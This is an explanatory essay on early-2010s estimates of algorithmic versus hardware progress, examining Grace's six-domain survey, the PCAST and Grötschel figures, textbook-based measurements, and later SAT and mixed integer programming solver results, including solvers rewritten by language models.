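# Early-2010s surveys of algorithmic progress, and how they held up after deep learning

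## What were the early surveys of algorithmic progress?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, exact enough for a machine to follow. Algorithmic progress means finding procedures that achieve more with the same amount of computation, or as much with less. Computing has also advanced because machines became faster and cheaper, and between about 2004 and 2013 several reports and lectures compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware. Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at a research institute in Berkeley, California, made the widest comparison in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She estimated that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

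### What there is to compare

A better algorithm can solve a problem faster on the same machine. For example, to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program that reads from the top down may need a million comparisons. A program that checks the middle name, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats needs at most twenty. The gain depends on the size of the problem. On a list of ten names, the second program needs up to four comparisons and the first up to ten, a difference nobody would notice.

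Other algorithms improve by giving better answers. A newer chess program wins more games than an older one on the same computer with the same computing time, and a newer speech recogniser gets fewer words wrong. These gains are hard to compare with gains in hardware, because there is no obvious way to convert a percentage point of accuracy into doublings of processor speed.

Hardware progress means more computation per second or per dollar, and is usually summed up as Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the density of transistors in integrated circuits would keep doubling every one to two years. According to *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by PCAST, the council of scientists and engineers that advises the US president, the law held for 45 years, during which the computing power of microprocessors grew about a millionfold. PCAST pointed out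 that turning a denser chip into a faster computer also takes new circuit designs, processor architectures and system software, so even "hardware" gains include a good deal of computer science.

A third way to get more computation is to buy more of it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2004) describes the Gordon Bell Prize, which goes each year to the scientific application with the highest sustained speed on a real machine. The 1988 winner ran at one billion operations per second and the 2003 winner at 35 trillion, a 35,000-fold rise in fifteen years. Moore's law alone would have given about ten doublings, or a factor of a thousand. Much of the rest came from running many processors in parallel. A machine with more processors generally costs more, so at least part of the rise reflects bigger purchases rather than better hardware.

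For games, the surveys use the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength on which only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player stands *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

When two players' ratings differ by 100 points, the stronger player's expected share of the game points is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64 percent. In the middle of the range, doubling the computing power gave Go programs of the time roughly this advantage. Grace gives a program about a 65 percent chance of beating a copy of itself that has half the computing power.

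### Reports that argued for investment, and lectures on optimisation

Well before the first surveys of algorithmic progress, operations researchers were saying that algorithms had improved as much as computers. Operations researchers look for the best plan under a set of constraints, such as which factory should make which product or which crew should fly which route. When the constraints and the goal are linear, the task is called linear programming; when some of the quantities must also be whole numbers, it is called mixed integer programming. *The Age of Optimization*, a 1994 paper, rated the previous decade's advances in algorithms as highly as those in computer technology. By then, new methods could solve linear programs with more than a million variables. In *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of the journal *Operations Research*, Bixby (2002)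 gave a personal account of how the field's software developed. Robert Bixby wrote as a practitioner, affiliated with both the software company ILOG and Rice University.

The energy department's 2004 report extended the comparison to physics and chemistry. It grew out of a workshop in June 2003. In *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, David Keyes, an applied mathematician at Columbia University, recalls that the department asked more than 300 computational scientists what they would do with a hundred or a thousand times as much computing power, and what algorithms and software they would need to use it. Keyes led the editing of their answers into two volumes. The second has eleven chapters on scientific fields, from particle accelerators to underground fluid flow, and sixteen on mathematical methods and computer science.

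Only a few of these pages compare algorithms with hardware. A passage in the nanoscience chapter does so for simulations of magnetic materials, relying on the physicist David Landau, and a chart in the plasma chapter does so for nuclear fusion research. These comparisons were incidental, because the U.S. Department of Energy wanted a case for "major, new, carefully balanced investments" in simulation, including algorithm research alongside computing facilities, networks and staff. Keyes and his fellow editors report one criticism of the first volume, that it presumed faster simulation and then collected scientists' ideas for using it. The choice of examples is a more serious concern when comparing algorithms with hardware. Grace, who later used the fusion chart, thought its cases had probably been selected because they displayed progress.

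Two lectures on optimisation followed, one by Martin Grötschel of the Konrad Zuse Centre in Berlin in 2009 and one by Bixby in Montréal in May 2010. Bixby's slides covered versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed integer programs, released between 1991 and 2007. The test set held 1,852 problems drawn from real applications, and the details suggested to Grace that the testers had run every version on the same hardware at about the same time. This makes it one of the cleanest measurements of algorithmic progress in the early literature. Bixby also showed figures for a newer solver, Gurobi, which Gurobi's developers had collected. Grötschel's best-known example used a single production-planning problem and split the speedup over fifteen years between processors and algorithms. Grace thought it very likely that this problem was chosen because its speedup was large.

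Grötschel's example reached a far larger audience in December 2010, when PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, cited it in a review of federal research in networking and information technology. In a one-page sidebar titled "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", PCAST wrote that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its evidence was two figures from Grötschel, one for linear programming and one for mixed integer programming. PCAST wrote that algorithms had also improved remarkably in speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics, but gave no numbers for these areas because the improvement was as much in quality as in running time.

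The PCAST report also argued for more funding. It told the president that the country was investing far less in computing research than the four billion dollars a year in the federal budget suggested, since much of that money supported research in other fields, and it estimated that new work would need at least a billion dollars annually. Three members of the working group, Lazowska, Graham and Shaw (2011), were open about this purpose in an essay also titled *Designing a Digital Future*. They began by asking why the federal government should pay for computing research at all, and presented the report as a compelling answer. This purpose doesn't make Grötschel's figures wrong, but it does make them a poor guide to the typical algorithm, because a writer who needs one example to make a case will naturally choose the most striking one available.

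### Grace's survey of 2013

Grace had a different reason to be interested. She wrote her survey as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied what might happen once machines became more intelligent than people. One possibility that concerned the institute was an "intelligence explosion", in which software that can improve software improves itself, then uses its new abilities to do so again. MIRI said in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* that it had collected the data to shed light on the economics of such a process. Nobody could observe an intelligence explosion, but people had been improving algorithms for decades, and the record of their progress seemed a reasonable place to start.

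Grace opened with questions about the shape of progress:

- How fast do algorithms improve? If they reliably became twice as good in anything from half a year to five years, she suggested, an intelligence explosion might take about as long.
- Is progress smooth or lumpy? Large jumps would let a small group get far ahead of its competitors, and would give everyone else less warning.
- Does rapid early progress give way to diminishing returns, or does improvement accelerate?
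- How much comes at once from large insights, and how much from tinkering afterwards?

She also wanted to know whether progress depended on the number of people working in an area, and how much they gained by sharing information. She could say little about either, because it is hard to find out how many hours someone spent on a chess program or how many of its ideas came from other people. Most of her data therefore concern results rather than inputs. She looked briefly at the effect of sharing in open-source chess programs. Some programmers credited these with a great deal, but she found no general burst of improvement in the ratings that she could attribute to them.

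The survey is about fifty pages long, mostly charts with short commentary. Grace called it "a collection of first glances" and said she would not analyse the data extensively. She looked for areas where improvement was easy to measure and took whatever records existed: competition results, rating lists, tables of record-breaking computations, lecture slides, and a few emails from experts. She knew this selection could overstate the rate of progress, because people talk about the problems on which progress has been fast and may improve faster at whatever they measure. She advised trusting competitions more than histories written after the event, and treating many of the estimates as optimistic.

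The strength of the evidence varies greatly across the six domains. The first is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true. Grace had 190,074 SAT results from three competitions, covering 3,015 separate problems. For physics simulation she had the fusion chart from the energy department's report, which came with little explanation, and the same report's passage about magnetic materials. For mixed integer programming she used the lectures by Bixby and Grötschel. In those two fields she repeated the earlier claims with warnings, so her survey's agreement with them is not independent confirmation. She compiled her own data mainly for SAT, chess, Go and factoring, which means splitting a large whole number into the primes that multiply to give it. For machine learning she gathered published test results and the impressions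 of people in the field.

Grace's main finding was that, for tasks in these areas, algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, mostly through small improvements that form a fairly smooth curve over the years. Because speedups multiply, the comparison is easiest to read in doublings. If hardware doubled in speed ten times, algorithms added the equivalent of another five to ten doublings. The table gives her finding for each domain, with chess and Go in separate rows. The unit for Go is the stone, an extra move that the weaker player receives as a handicap, which corresponds to about one amateur rank.

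| Domain | Improvement found | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | 5–15% a year in recent competitions, depending on the type of problem | Small; the competitions used the same or similar machines |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half, on very noisy estimates |
| Go | About one stone a year over three decades | Around half |
| Factoring | Record size up by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades | Unclear; the computing power used grew ten-thousand-fold |
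| Physics simulation | Exponential growth in effective speed, in selected cases | Roughly half |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed of some algorithms roughly doubled each year | None; modern hardware throughout |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with some vision tasks recently faster | Not estimated |

The headline range of 50 to 100 percent has been repeated more widely than its caveats. *Trends in algorithmic progress*, an AI Impacts reference page, does qualify the range, giving it "with low confidence" and noting that nobody has updated the individual findings since 2013.

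That date matters most for the last row of the table. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units, trained by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It began to dominate computer vision and speech recognition in about 2012, and in October of that year a deep network won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. Grace last revised her report fourteen months later, in December 2013. She included the ImageNet result as anecdotal evidence, in an email from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, but her charts for speech recognition and translation come from evaluations published in 2009.

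## How did they separate better algorithms from faster computers?

A planning program from 2003 usually ran on a much faster machine than its predecessor from 1988, so a plain record of results mixes progress in algorithms with progress in hardware. The early surveys had three ways to separate the two. One was to run programs from different dates on the same computer. Another was to estimate how much of the improvement came from faster hardware and subtract that from the total. When neither was possible, the remaining option was to accept the split stated by an expert in the field.

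### Three methods

Running old and new programs on the same machine comes closest to an experiment. The tester gives a release from each year the same problems and compares the times, so any difference must come from the software. Grace relied on such tests for SAT solving and mixed integer programming, though the hardware wasn't always identical. The SAT competitions of 2007 and 2009 used the same 3.00 GHz processors, but in 2011 the organisers switched to machines with a newer chip, a lower clock speed and far more memory.

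To summarize the speedups on hundreds of problems in one number, Grace divided the new time by the old for each problem and averaged the ratios. Solving times in the SAT competitions ranged over about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so comparing total times would have reflected only the hardest problems. For example, if one problem drops from 1,000 seconds to 400 and another from 1 second to 0.8, the total time falls by 60 percent, almost entirely because of the slow problem. The average ratio is 0.6, a fall of 40 percent. Grace left timeouts out of the averages so that changes in which problems were solvable at all wouldn't distort them. As a result, a solver gets no credit in the average for solving a problem that no earlier solver could.

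For chess and Go she used subtraction, because most of the ratings came from games on whatever machines people had at the time. With made-up but plausible numbers, the calculation goes like this:

1. Find the total gain, say 50 Elo points a year.
2. Estimate how often hardware doubled in speed, say every two years.
3. Measure what one doubling is worth, for example by playing a program against a copy of itself with half the computing power. Say the answer is 50 points.
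4. Hardware then explains 25 of the 50 points a year, and the other 25 go to algorithms.

The result depends heavily on the third number. If a doubling were worth 80 points, algorithms would account for only 10 points a year. One older estimate for chess, applied to 1978 to 1989, implied that software contributed nothing, which Grace thought implausible.

Subtracting hardware's contribution also requires an assumption about the machines people used. On the online server that supplied much of the Go data, programmers could use any hardware they liked, and they tended to use more impressive machines for important tournaments. If they had more computing power than the tester assumes, the resulting improvement is counted as algorithmic progress. A doubling of computing power also helps some programs more than others. When a new algorithm makes better use of a fast machine than the old one did,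 part of the gain comes from the algorithm and hardware together, and the share attributed to hardware depends on which program the tester used to measure the effect of a doubling.

For physics simulation, Grace took the split from the energy department's 2004 report. For magnetic materials, for example, the report attributes three orders of magnitude of improvement between 1970 and 1995 to hardware and another seven to algorithms. A reader can't check such figures without redoing the underlying work.

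In "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains", Katja Grace did not separate the gains from algorithms and hardware for factoring or machine learning. Factoring records have no time limit, so a proper comparison would need the number of digits people could factor in a fixed time, which nobody had recorded. For machine learning, she reported error rates and accuracy scores without adjusting for hardware.

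### Grötschel's 82 years

The most quoted split between hardware and algorithmic gains in this literature is PCAST's, taken from Grötschel's production-planning problem. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, later criticised PCAST for drawing a sweeping conclusion from a single case study.

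The hardware and algorithm factors multiply, so adding them and crediting algorithms with 43,000 parts out of 44,000, or 98 percent, is meaningless. Shares of the time saved don't separate the two either, because whichever improvement is counted first accounts for nearly all of the saving. Faster hardware alone cuts 82 years to 30 days, saving 99.9 percent of the time, while the better algorithm alone cuts 82 years to about 17 hours, saving more than 99.9 percent.

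Logarithms solve this, because they turn multiplication into addition:

log₁₀(43,000,000) = log₁₀(1,000) + log₁₀(43,000)

7.63 = 3.00 + 4.63

Hardware accounts for 3.00 of the 7.63 orders of magnitude, or 39 percent, and algorithms account for the other 61 percent, regardless of which improvements came first. In doublings, hardware contributed about ten and algorithms a little over fifteen. Algorithmic gains on this problem were therefore about 150 percent as large as hardware gains, above Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent. Optimisation researchers were already counting this way. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) quotes Bixby's earlier conclusion that three orders of magnitude from machines and three from algorithms "add up to six orders of magnitude in solving power".

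The 82-year figure seems to be an extrapolation from a test that Bixby (2015) describes in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. In November 2002, he ran the first version of the CPLEX solver, from 1988, on a planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, using a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. It took 29.8 days. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making it about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years. The yearly speedups also match those that Grace worked out from Grötschel's lecture, so this is very probably the same model.

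If so, only the 43,000 in the famous split is a measurement, made on one machine. The 1,000 looks like a round estimate of how much faster computers had become. Because the shares are calculated from logarithms, an error in that estimate would change them little. Replacing 1,000 with 500 or 2,000 would make hardware's share 37 or 42 percent. Bixby also notes on his slide that the algorithm was George Dantzig's primal simplex method, which dates from 1947, so much of the gain attributed to algorithms came from refining an old method.

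A more serious weakness is that this is only one problem. Solving it became about 91 times faster between 1997 and 2003, with speed more than doubling each year on average. For 1997 to 2001, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* reports an average speedup of 2.3 times over 677 problems, or about 23 percent a year. This average is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* speedups, which limits the influence of a few huge speedups. The periods don't match exactly, but no plausible adjustment for that would close the gap.

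A broader comparison for linear programming also gives a milder result. In *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)*, Borndörfer and Grötschel (2012) cite Bixby's figures for 1988 to 2004, which show a speedup of 3,300 times from algorithms and 1,600 times from machines. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 52 percent of the combined speedup and machines for 48 percent. The comparison still favors algorithms somewhat, because it sets the primal simplex method against the best of three methods.

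The same arithmetic puts two of Grace's own domains, SAT solving and mixed integer programming, outside her headline range of 50 to 100 percent of hardware's gains. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, SAT solvers that need 15 percent less time each year, the top of her range for SAT, take a little over four years to double in speed, so they gain slightly less than half as much as hardware. At 5 percent a year, they gain about 15 percent as much. Mixed integer programming, which doubles in speed every year, gains twice as much as hardware. Her estimates for chess, Go and physics are at the top of the headline range, because hardware accounts for about half of the total progress in each. She gave no calculation leading from these figures to the headline range, which is best read as a rough judgement about where the middle lies.

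### Fast on one scale, slow on another

Dividing progress between hardware and algorithms doesn't settle whether it is speeding up or slowing down. Grace warned that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. Her example was chess, where a program searches a tree of possible moves. She cites an estimate that the program must run six times as fast to look one level deeper.

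If a chess program's speed doubles ten times, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, to about a thousand times the original. Its search depth increases by only about four levels, because depth grows with the logarithm of speed. Its Elo rating rises in a straight line if each doubling adds the same number of points. The same program can therefore seem to be improving rapidly or slowing down, depending on whether one plots the positions it examines or the yearly percentage increase in its depth.

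Percentages also make progress hard to measure in machine learning. Going from 30 to 31 percent accuracy removes one seventieth of a translation system's errors, while going from 90 to 91 percent removes a tenth, and Grace argued that the second improvement adds far more to the software's usefulness. Her finding that machine learning had "steeply diminishing" progress is based on percentage accuracy, and might have looked different if she had measured remaining errors instead.

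No scale is neutral, so Grace suggested choosing one to suit the question. To predict whether self-improvement would accelerate, she thought one should probably measure its output in the same units as its input. If faster software is the input to the next round of research, then one should plot speed.

### How the examples were picked

A badly chosen example is a poor guide to algorithms in general, even if its gains are split perfectly between algorithms and hardware. Choosing cases for a reason linked to the result creates a bias called a selection effect. In Grace's survey, the obvious source of this bias is the reports that argued for funding, but it is not the only one.

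The choice of benchmarks, the standard problems on which programmers compare their work, can also distort measured progress. Organisers can't compare programs using a problem that all of them solve instantly or that none can solve, so the problems that stay in use tend to be those where improvement is visible. Grace raised this concern about the SAT problems that were reused from one competition to the next. Because the organisers publish their problems, programmers could also have tuned their solvers to the reused ones. As a partial check on such tuning, Grace found that solvers improved more on randomly generated problems, which were new every time, than on the reused ones.

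Dropping easy problems can also raise the measured rate of progress. Bixby's test of CPLEX used 1,852 problems from a library of 2,791, after the testers removed 559 as too easy, along with duplicates and a few that were too hard. Removing the easy ones is reasonable, since there is little need to solve them faster. But in the SAT data, progress on the easiest problems was only about half as fast as on the hardest. If the same holds for mixed integer programming, a library without its easy problems will show faster progress than the full one.

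Grace preferred areas where improvement was easy to measure, which introduces a further bias. It is easy to test a speech recogniser on a fixed set of recordings but hard to test how many everyday situations it can handle, which users care about more. If developers work to raise the test score, it will rise faster than the recogniser's usefulness.

She ranked competitions above retrospective studies because competition organisers choose the problems before they know the results. For the same reason, she ranked problems singled out early above those picked after some progress had been made. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, for example, had collected problems to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. The time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, on unspecified hardware. In the competitions, problems reused two years later took on average 35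 percent less time. Part of the gap may be genuine, since the competition data start in 2007 and the biggest gains may have come earlier, but much of it must be due to the choice of problems.

By this ranking, Grace's best evidence shows some of the slowest progress. SAT solvers in competitions improved more slowly than hardware, while algorithms improved much faster than hardware in the solver tests and Grötschel's example, both assembled after the fact. Selecting favorable examples would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove selection, because the problems themselves differ as well as how people chose them. Grace thought an optimistic sample was still useful if readers took it as the high end of progress.

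### A sample drawn from textbooks

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), MIT researchers Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson took their examples from textbooks, so that people with a success to report would not be choosing them. They picked 11 areas of computer science from university syllabuses and used one textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57 books. They then traced the problems in these books through 1,137 research papers and grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each containing all the algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list.

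They timed nothing. Their measure was worst-case complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*, when the input is as awkward as possible. It ignores constant factors, so an algorithm with 0.5(*n*² + *n*) steps counts as *n*². The improvement from an old algorithm to a new one is

steps of the old algorithm at size *n* / steps of the new algorithm at size *n*.

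In 1977, the first method for finding the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of *n* numbers took *n*³ steps. Within two years researchers had cut this to *n*² and then to *n* log *n*, and in 1982 they cut it to *n*. Going from *n*³ to *n*² alone reduces the number of steps by a factor of a million for a list of a million numbers, but only by a factor of ten for a list of ten.

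Sherry and Thompson turned these ratios into average yearly rates and compared them with the growth of processor speed on a standard test from 1978 to 2017. The result depends heavily on the size of the problem:

| Size of input | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

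Their earlier draft, which sorted the algorithms into 128 families, had 17, 30 and 45 percent in the middle column, so the finding doesn't depend on how they grouped the algorithms. That draft also puts the growth in hardware speed at 50,000-fold since 1978, or about 32 percent a year. By that figure, the median family gained about a fifth as much as hardware on a log scale for problems of a thousand items, half as much for a million and nine tenths as much for a billion. Grace's 50 to 100 percent is close to the median for large problems but much too high for small ones.

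The families varied enormously around the median. Just under half improved little or not at all, even at the largest problem size. Some had already reached the mathematical optimum, some had perhaps attracted little attention, and some remained impractical at any realistic size. But 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, typically because someone found a method whose number of steps grew as a fixed power of *n* to replace one whose number of steps grew exponentially. Every domain in Grace's survey improved, as one would expect from a search for areas where improvement was easy to measure.

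The two studies measure different things, though. Sherry and Thompson included only problems with an exact answer that the algorithm is guaranteed to find, which excludes chess, Go, speech and vision. They also counted replacing one exponential algorithm with another as zero improvement, reasoning that large problems would remain impossible to solve. This is fair for worst cases, but solvers handle large practical examples of SAT and mixed integer programming, even though every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. Sherry and Thompson's rule would count the gains Grace recorded on these problems as zero.

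Sherry and Thompson's measure also affects how smooth progress looks. They found that algorithms advance in large, infrequent steps, with an average of 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm, whereas Grace found fairly smooth curves. Sherry and Thompson measure worst-case complexity, which doesn't change when careful engineering makes a solver 20 percent faster every year, so only the jumps can appear in their data.

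They checked whether ignoring constant factors mattered, and it made almost no difference for the 65 percent of algorithm families where they could reconstruct the full count of steps. The best-known exception is multiplying large matrices, where the methods with the lowest complexity have such large constant factors that, as far as they knew, nobody had used them.

Worst-case complexity can still be a very poor guide to how well an algorithm works in practice, and linear programming is the clearest case. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves any linear program in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size. Nobody has found a version of the simplex method with the same guarantee, so in theory the ellipsoid method was a breakthrough. But in a list of which methods people use in practice, Borndörfer and Grötschel call it a "total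 failure" and rate the simplex method good. Measured by worst-case complexity, the 43,500-fold speedup on Bixby's planning model, which came from the simplex method, would not count as an improvement.

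## Did solvers for logic and planning problems keep their pace?

SAT solvers and mixed integer programming solvers both kept improving after Grace's survey, though the later evidence is hard to compare with hers. The most direct evidence for SAT is an experiment with a twenty-year-old computer, in which better algorithms achieved about as much as better hardware. In Grace's data, mixed integer programming solvers doubled in speed every year. A later comparison found that they doubled in speed about every three and a half years, still faster than hardware improved.

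### SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011

A SAT formula is a list of conditions called clauses, such as "A is true or B is false", that must all hold at once. A solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values the guess forces, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. In the late 1990s programmers added clause learning, in which the solver works out which guesses caused each contradiction and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Leading solvers still work this way, so Grace's data, which begin in 2007, cover refinements to an existing method.

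Grace started with 1,294 industrial and handcrafted problems from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions. She focused on 189 that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one entrant had solved, and compared each problem's fastest time in one competition with its fastest time in the next.

| | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of new time / old time | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
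| Fall in solving time per year | 13% | 36% | 19% |
| Problems that first took under 1 second | 8% | 21% | 9% |
| Problems that first took 1 to 100 seconds | 12% | 21% | 14% |
| Problems that first took over 100 seconds | 16% | 43% | 24% |

The 36 percent figure for 2009 to 2011 is the least reliable overall figure, because it rests on only 51 problems and the organisers changed machines in 2011. Grace thought the new machines probably couldn't explain the whole difference between the two intervals. The later interval also had a larger share of hard problems, but every difficulty group improved faster than in the earlier interval.

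For randomly generated problems, she could compare only types of problem, not individual ones. The time to solve a fairly quick problem of each type (the 25th percentile) fell by 12 percent a year on average, and the time for a fairly slow one (the 75th percentile) fell by 29 percent. She estimates SAT progress at 5 to 15 percent a year in her summary and about ten percent in her conclusion. Both estimates look cautious next to averages of 12, 19 and 29 percent.

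If solving times fall by a fraction *r* each year, speed doubles every

ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*) years.

If solving time falls 10 percent a year, it halves in 6.6 years, and if it falls 19 percent a year, it halves in 3.3 years. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 to 24 months, algorithms improve 23 to 30 percent as fast as hardware at the lower rate and 46 to 61 percent as fast at the higher one. Even the higher rate therefore only just reaches the survey's headline range.

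Part of the shortfall comes from Grace's use of the arithmetic mean. Suppose one problem takes as long as before and another takes a hundredth of the time. The arithmetic mean of the ratios of new to old times is 0.505, which looks like a twofold speedup, while the geometric mean gives a tenfold one. Grace found that the ratios were spread almost evenly between zero and one, apart from a few problems that took much longer than before. If the ratios were spread exactly evenly over that range, the arithmetic mean would be 0.5, a doubling in speed every two years, and the geometric mean would be 0.37, a doubling about every 17 months. Studies of mixed integer programming use the geometric mean, so comparing her SAT figures with theirs understates the relative progress of SAT solvers.

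Grace identified another bias in the same direction. Solving times depend a good deal on luck, and her method gives extra weight to problems that some solver happened to finish unusually fast in the first year. Those problems will tend to take longer the next time even if solvers haven't changed.

### Old solvers on a new computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured progress in both hardware and solvers in one experiment. They used a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and a server from 2019. On each machine they ran three solvers released between 1996 and 2003 and three released between 2016 and 2019. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

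| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of old solvers* | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of new solvers* | 94 | 191 |

On average, new solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems, and old solvers on the new machine solved 80. But both groups reach 124 if one counts every problem that at least one solver in the group could finish. Fichte and colleagues concluded that neither group was a clear winner, though the new solvers had a slight advantage.

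The old solvers solved 53 problems on the old machine. The new machine alone added 27, and the new solvers alone added 41. Changing both added 138, about twice the 68 from adding the separate gains.

This doesn't prove that solvers and machines helped each other, because the number of problems solved is a rough measure of speed. A problem counts as unsolved whether the solver would have finished it in 901 seconds or in a century. Suppose a faster machine and a better solver each cut all solving times tenfold. Suppose also that, of the problems the old solver can't finish on the old machine, 20 would take up to 9,000 seconds and another 80 would take between 9,000 and 90,000. Either improvement alone adds 20 solved problems, but the two together add 100, even though neither makes the other more effective. The count also can't exceed 200, and the new solvers on the new machine came close to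 that, so a still better solver could hardly have raised it.

Even so, some of the results are hard to explain without an interaction between solver and hardware. Grasp and MapleSat19 solved almost the same number of problems on the old machine, but on the new one Grasp solved 3 more and MapleSat19 solved 118 more. Fichte and colleagues suspected that developers had tuned some modern solvers to modern processors.

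Their set-up biased the comparison in both directions. The memory limit left most of the new machine's 128 gigabytes idle, and they excluded solvers that use many processor cores at once, so the new hardware could help less. The new solvers probably also had an advantage, because developers had widely used this set of problems for tuning. Fichte and colleagues also left out the largest recent competition problems, which they thought the old machine could not run.

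### SAT solvers since 2011

Two pioneers of clause learning, João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, have argued that SAT solving has had no major breakthrough in performance for almost two decades. Armin Biere (2023) set out to refute this claim in a talk on what he calls the SAT Museum. He ran 24 competition winners from 1992 to 2022 on the same hardware, using competition problems from six different years, and concluded that solvers "are getting faster and faster". He reached the same conclusion in a later version of the talk, which added the 2023 winner and problems. Biere has a stake in the result because he develops two of the leading solvers, Kissat and CaDiCaL. The two claims are compatible, because a long run of small improvements can make solvers much faster without any one of them being a breakthrough.

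A test by someone outside that group supports him for the late 2010s. For Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), Lars Kotthoff of the University of Wyoming took the top, median and bottom-ranked solvers from each year between 2016 and 2020. He ran all 15 on the same hardware, using the 400 problems from the main track of the 2020 competition. The best solvers hardly improved between 2016 and 2018, then improved a lot in 2019 and again in 2020. The median solver of 2019 beat the winners from 2016, 2017 and 2018.

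Kotthoff traced the gains to two sources, which he judged about equally important. Kissat, the 2020 winner, owed its lead almost entirely to more efficient data structures and algorithms for known techniques, while some other solvers contributed new ways of choosing what to try next. Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues (2026), who work on Kissat with Biere, similarly credit its later victories in all categories of the main track to seven additions or improvements. Most of these simplify the formula before or during the search.

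The competition results can't be used to calculate a yearly rate of progress, because the problems change. The main-track winner officially solved 327 problems in 2025 and 276 in 2026, but this drop isn't evidence that solvers got worse. The results only compare entrants within a year, and the size of the winner's lead depends on the measure. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* describes the solvers ranked below Kissat as far behind it. *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kissat solved 153 of the problems that have a solution and the runner-up solved 152. The gap is larger in the official score, PAR-2, which averages the solving times and counts each failure as twice the time limit. Kissat scored 1,271 seconds and the runner-up 1,668.

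In the 2025 SAT Competition, a modified version of Kissat called AE-Kissat-MAB beat the solver from Biere's team, which develops Kissat, on problems that have a solution. It solved 173 to their solver's 163, and its PAR-2 score, an average runtime with a penalty for unsolved problems, was about half as large. Biere's team had published its code, and another group improved on it within a year.

The 2026 results give some idea of how much extra hardware helps. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, whose researchers develop the parallel solver Mallob, reports that the winner on a single processor core solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each (KIT, 2026). Mallob solved 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds each, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds each. The 800-core runs had up to 32 times the processor time per problem of the single-core runs. If the three tracks used the same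 problems, this extra computation yielded 25 more solutions, a gain of 9 percent.

### Solvers rewritten by language models

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system developed by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA in which one language model plans changes to a SAT solver and another edits the code. The system started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. After each round of edits, it checked the new version for wrong answers, timed it on that competition's 400 problems using 800 processor nodes, and passed the results back to the models. Over 70 rounds, it discarded 11 versions that crashed on some problems, 4 that failed the correctness checks and 9 that had become much slower.

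The solver improved quickly in the first five to ten rounds, partly by combining the strengths of the five originals, and more slowly afterwards. By about round 50 it did better on the 2024 problems than the human-written winner of 2025. That comparison favours the machine-edited solver, because the models had been working on those same problems.

The 2025 competition problems are a fairer test because the system's agents had not seen them during development. The three best versions of the system solved 347, 345 and 344 of them, while the official winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. The best version's lead of 13 problems is considerable, given that only three separate the two best human entries.

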